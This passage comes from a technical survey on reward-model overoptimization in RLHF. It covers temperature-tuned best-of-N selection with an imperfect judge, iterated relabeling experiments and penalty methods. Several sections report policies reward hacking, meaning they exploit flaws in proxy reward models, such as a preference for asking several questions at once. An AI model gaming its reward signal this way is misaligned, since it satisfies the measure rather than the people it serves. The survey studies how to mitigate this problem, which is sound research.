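Aouad and colleagues leave to future work adaptive collection, where earlier labels influence which pairs come next. Within their model, adaptive choice alone seems to help only a little. With M error-free comparisons, a knockout tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses, while their construction finds the best of about √(2M). The tournament therefore closes most of the gap between their construction and the ceiling, but it can't exceed the ceiling because each new response is still an average draw.

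A real reward model can do more because it generalizes. The first comparisons reveal which features high-reward responses share, so the developer can generate new responses that are better than average before anyone labels them. Two-stage sampling also depends on this generalization. The logarithmic ceiling is therefore a poor reason to expect later rounds of comparisons to add little.

### An intermediate temperature for an imperfect judge

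Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a model in which the best temperature can be calculated. Each question has a numerical answer. A trained regression model proposes answers that are normally distributed with mean m and variance v. A judge scores an answer y as

−(y − c)²,

where c is the value the judge considers correct. The procedure draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β). This is a softer version of best-of-N, which it becomes as β approaches zero. The aim is to minimize the average squared distance of the chosen answer from the truth.

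At very high temperatures the judge has almost no influence, and at very low ones its mistakes have too much. Expanding the error for large β, Halder and Pehlevan find the best temperature to be

β ≈ 4v × (1 − 2/N) × C₂/C₁,

where C₁ = v + 2(m − truth)(m − c) and C₂ = C₁ + (m − c)². Both constants must be positive, and N must exceed 2.

If the regression model is right on average, m equals the truth and the formula simplifies to

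β ≈ 4 × (1 − 2/N) × (v + g²),

where g is the judge's error. A worse judge therefore calls for a higher temperature, as does a wider spread of proposed answers. More samples also raise the best temperature, because they give the procedure more chances to find an answer close to the judge's mistaken target. At N = 4 the factor in the first brackets is 0.5, and at N = 50 it is 0.96.

The formula is accurate only when β is large compared with v. With unlimited samples, the chosen answer follows a tilted normal distribution, which gives an exact result for the same case. The best temperature is 4g² − 2v, or zero if this is negative. The table compares the two for v = 1, where picking an answer at random has an error of 1. (The exact values are original calculations.)

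| Judge's error g | β from the formula | Exact best β | Error at the exact best β | Error when always picking the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | near 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | 0.97 | 9 |

Always picking the top-scoring answer is best until the judge's error reaches about 0.7 standard deviations of the proposed answers, and the approximate formula is misleading in that range. With an error of 1 standard deviation, the top-scoring answer is no better than a random one, but selecting at β = 2 removes a quarter of the error. With a larger error, a high temperature mainly avoids harm, since even the best temperature hardly improves on random choice.

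If more labels reduced the judge's error towards zero, the best temperature in this model would reach zero after a finite number of labels, whereas under the square-root-log law it keeps falling slowly without reaching zero. The results differ because this judge has a simple functional form that labels could determine completely, while in the selection model each response has its own unrelated reward.

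Halder and Pehlevan also tested the prediction on school math problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the solutions and a 7-billion-parameter language model judging them. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate temperature. More detailed instructions made the judge stronger and lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts. Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative.

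*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the same soft selection with reward models trained on 10,000 to 46,000 comparisons. Where overoptimization occurred, a suitable temperature let the true reward reach the same peak as best-of-N and then stay almost flat as the number of samples grew. Overoptimization was worse with 25% label noise and with fewer comparisons. Some reward models were so poor that best-of-N lowered the true reward from the start, and using fewer samples or a higher β could only limit the decline.

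A developer can't compute the best β from these theories without knowing how wrong the reward model is. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes an alternative. The developer generates several responses to a small set of prompts, obtains their true rewards, and adjusts the strength of the tilt to maximize the average true reward on that set. The strength can be negative, which favors responses the reward model gives low scores, in case higher scores tend to go with lower true rewards.

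### Relabeling the optimized policy's responses

The other way to limit overoptimization is to label the optimized policy's own responses, refit the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict that splitting the same total distance d over k rounds raises the final gold reward by b × d × log k. This optimistically assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round add up. Under these assumptions, the highest achievable gain is proportional to the number of rounds.

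Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from the labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 410-million-parameter policy to maximize the proxy's reward. Most settings used eight random seeds.

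Each round of relabeling raised the best gold reward at a given KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed. But the improvement faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The gains were therefore much less regular than Gao and colleagues' assumptions imply.

Part of the improvement came from having more data. Training on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats, and by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as in the first. Two other methods kept the training set at its original size, one by using only the latest comparisons and the other by sampling from all rounds. Both still clearly outperformed the first round, so the source of the responses also mattered.

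This doesn't show how a developer should spend a fixed labeling budget. Even the reward model trained only on the latest comparisons depended on labels from earlier rounds, because the policy that produced the new responses was trained using those labels. A fair test would train a single-round reward model on 4,000 comparisons of responses from the starting policy, which the experiment did not do.

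The results also confirm that log M is a poor stopping rule for reinforcement learning. With 1,000 comparisons, log M is 6.9 nats, but the first-round policy's gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. The KL penalty in these runs (β = 0.0001) was too weak to work as a temperature in practice, so the number of training steps limited how far the policy moved.

Restarting the policy from the original model every round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round, as Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes, could not recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continued optimization had also made their responses less varied, which leaves less for new labels to correct. Starting partway between the original and the latest policy allowed steady improvement on average, but the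 worst runs still did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model that would not change if retrained on its own policy's responses. Known guarantees of reaching such a point require that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. They note that this condition generally fails in reinforcement learning, where small changes in reward can alter the policy a great deal. A higher β should help, because the policy then changes less when the reward changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeated relabeling converges more reliably at higher temperatures.

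Repeated optimization appears to be less useful without new responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO rounds that improve the responses in the dataset with rounds that update only the reference policy. Updating only the reference policy led to a lower win rate on prompts unlike those in training.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included the policy's own earlier replies. The policy still exploited some of the same weaknesses as in single-reply training, such as the reward model's preference for several questions at once. Adding penalties for such patterns as they emerged kept scores on a separate evaluation high during training. This method avoids collecting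 new comparisons each round, but it can only correct the patterns it detects.
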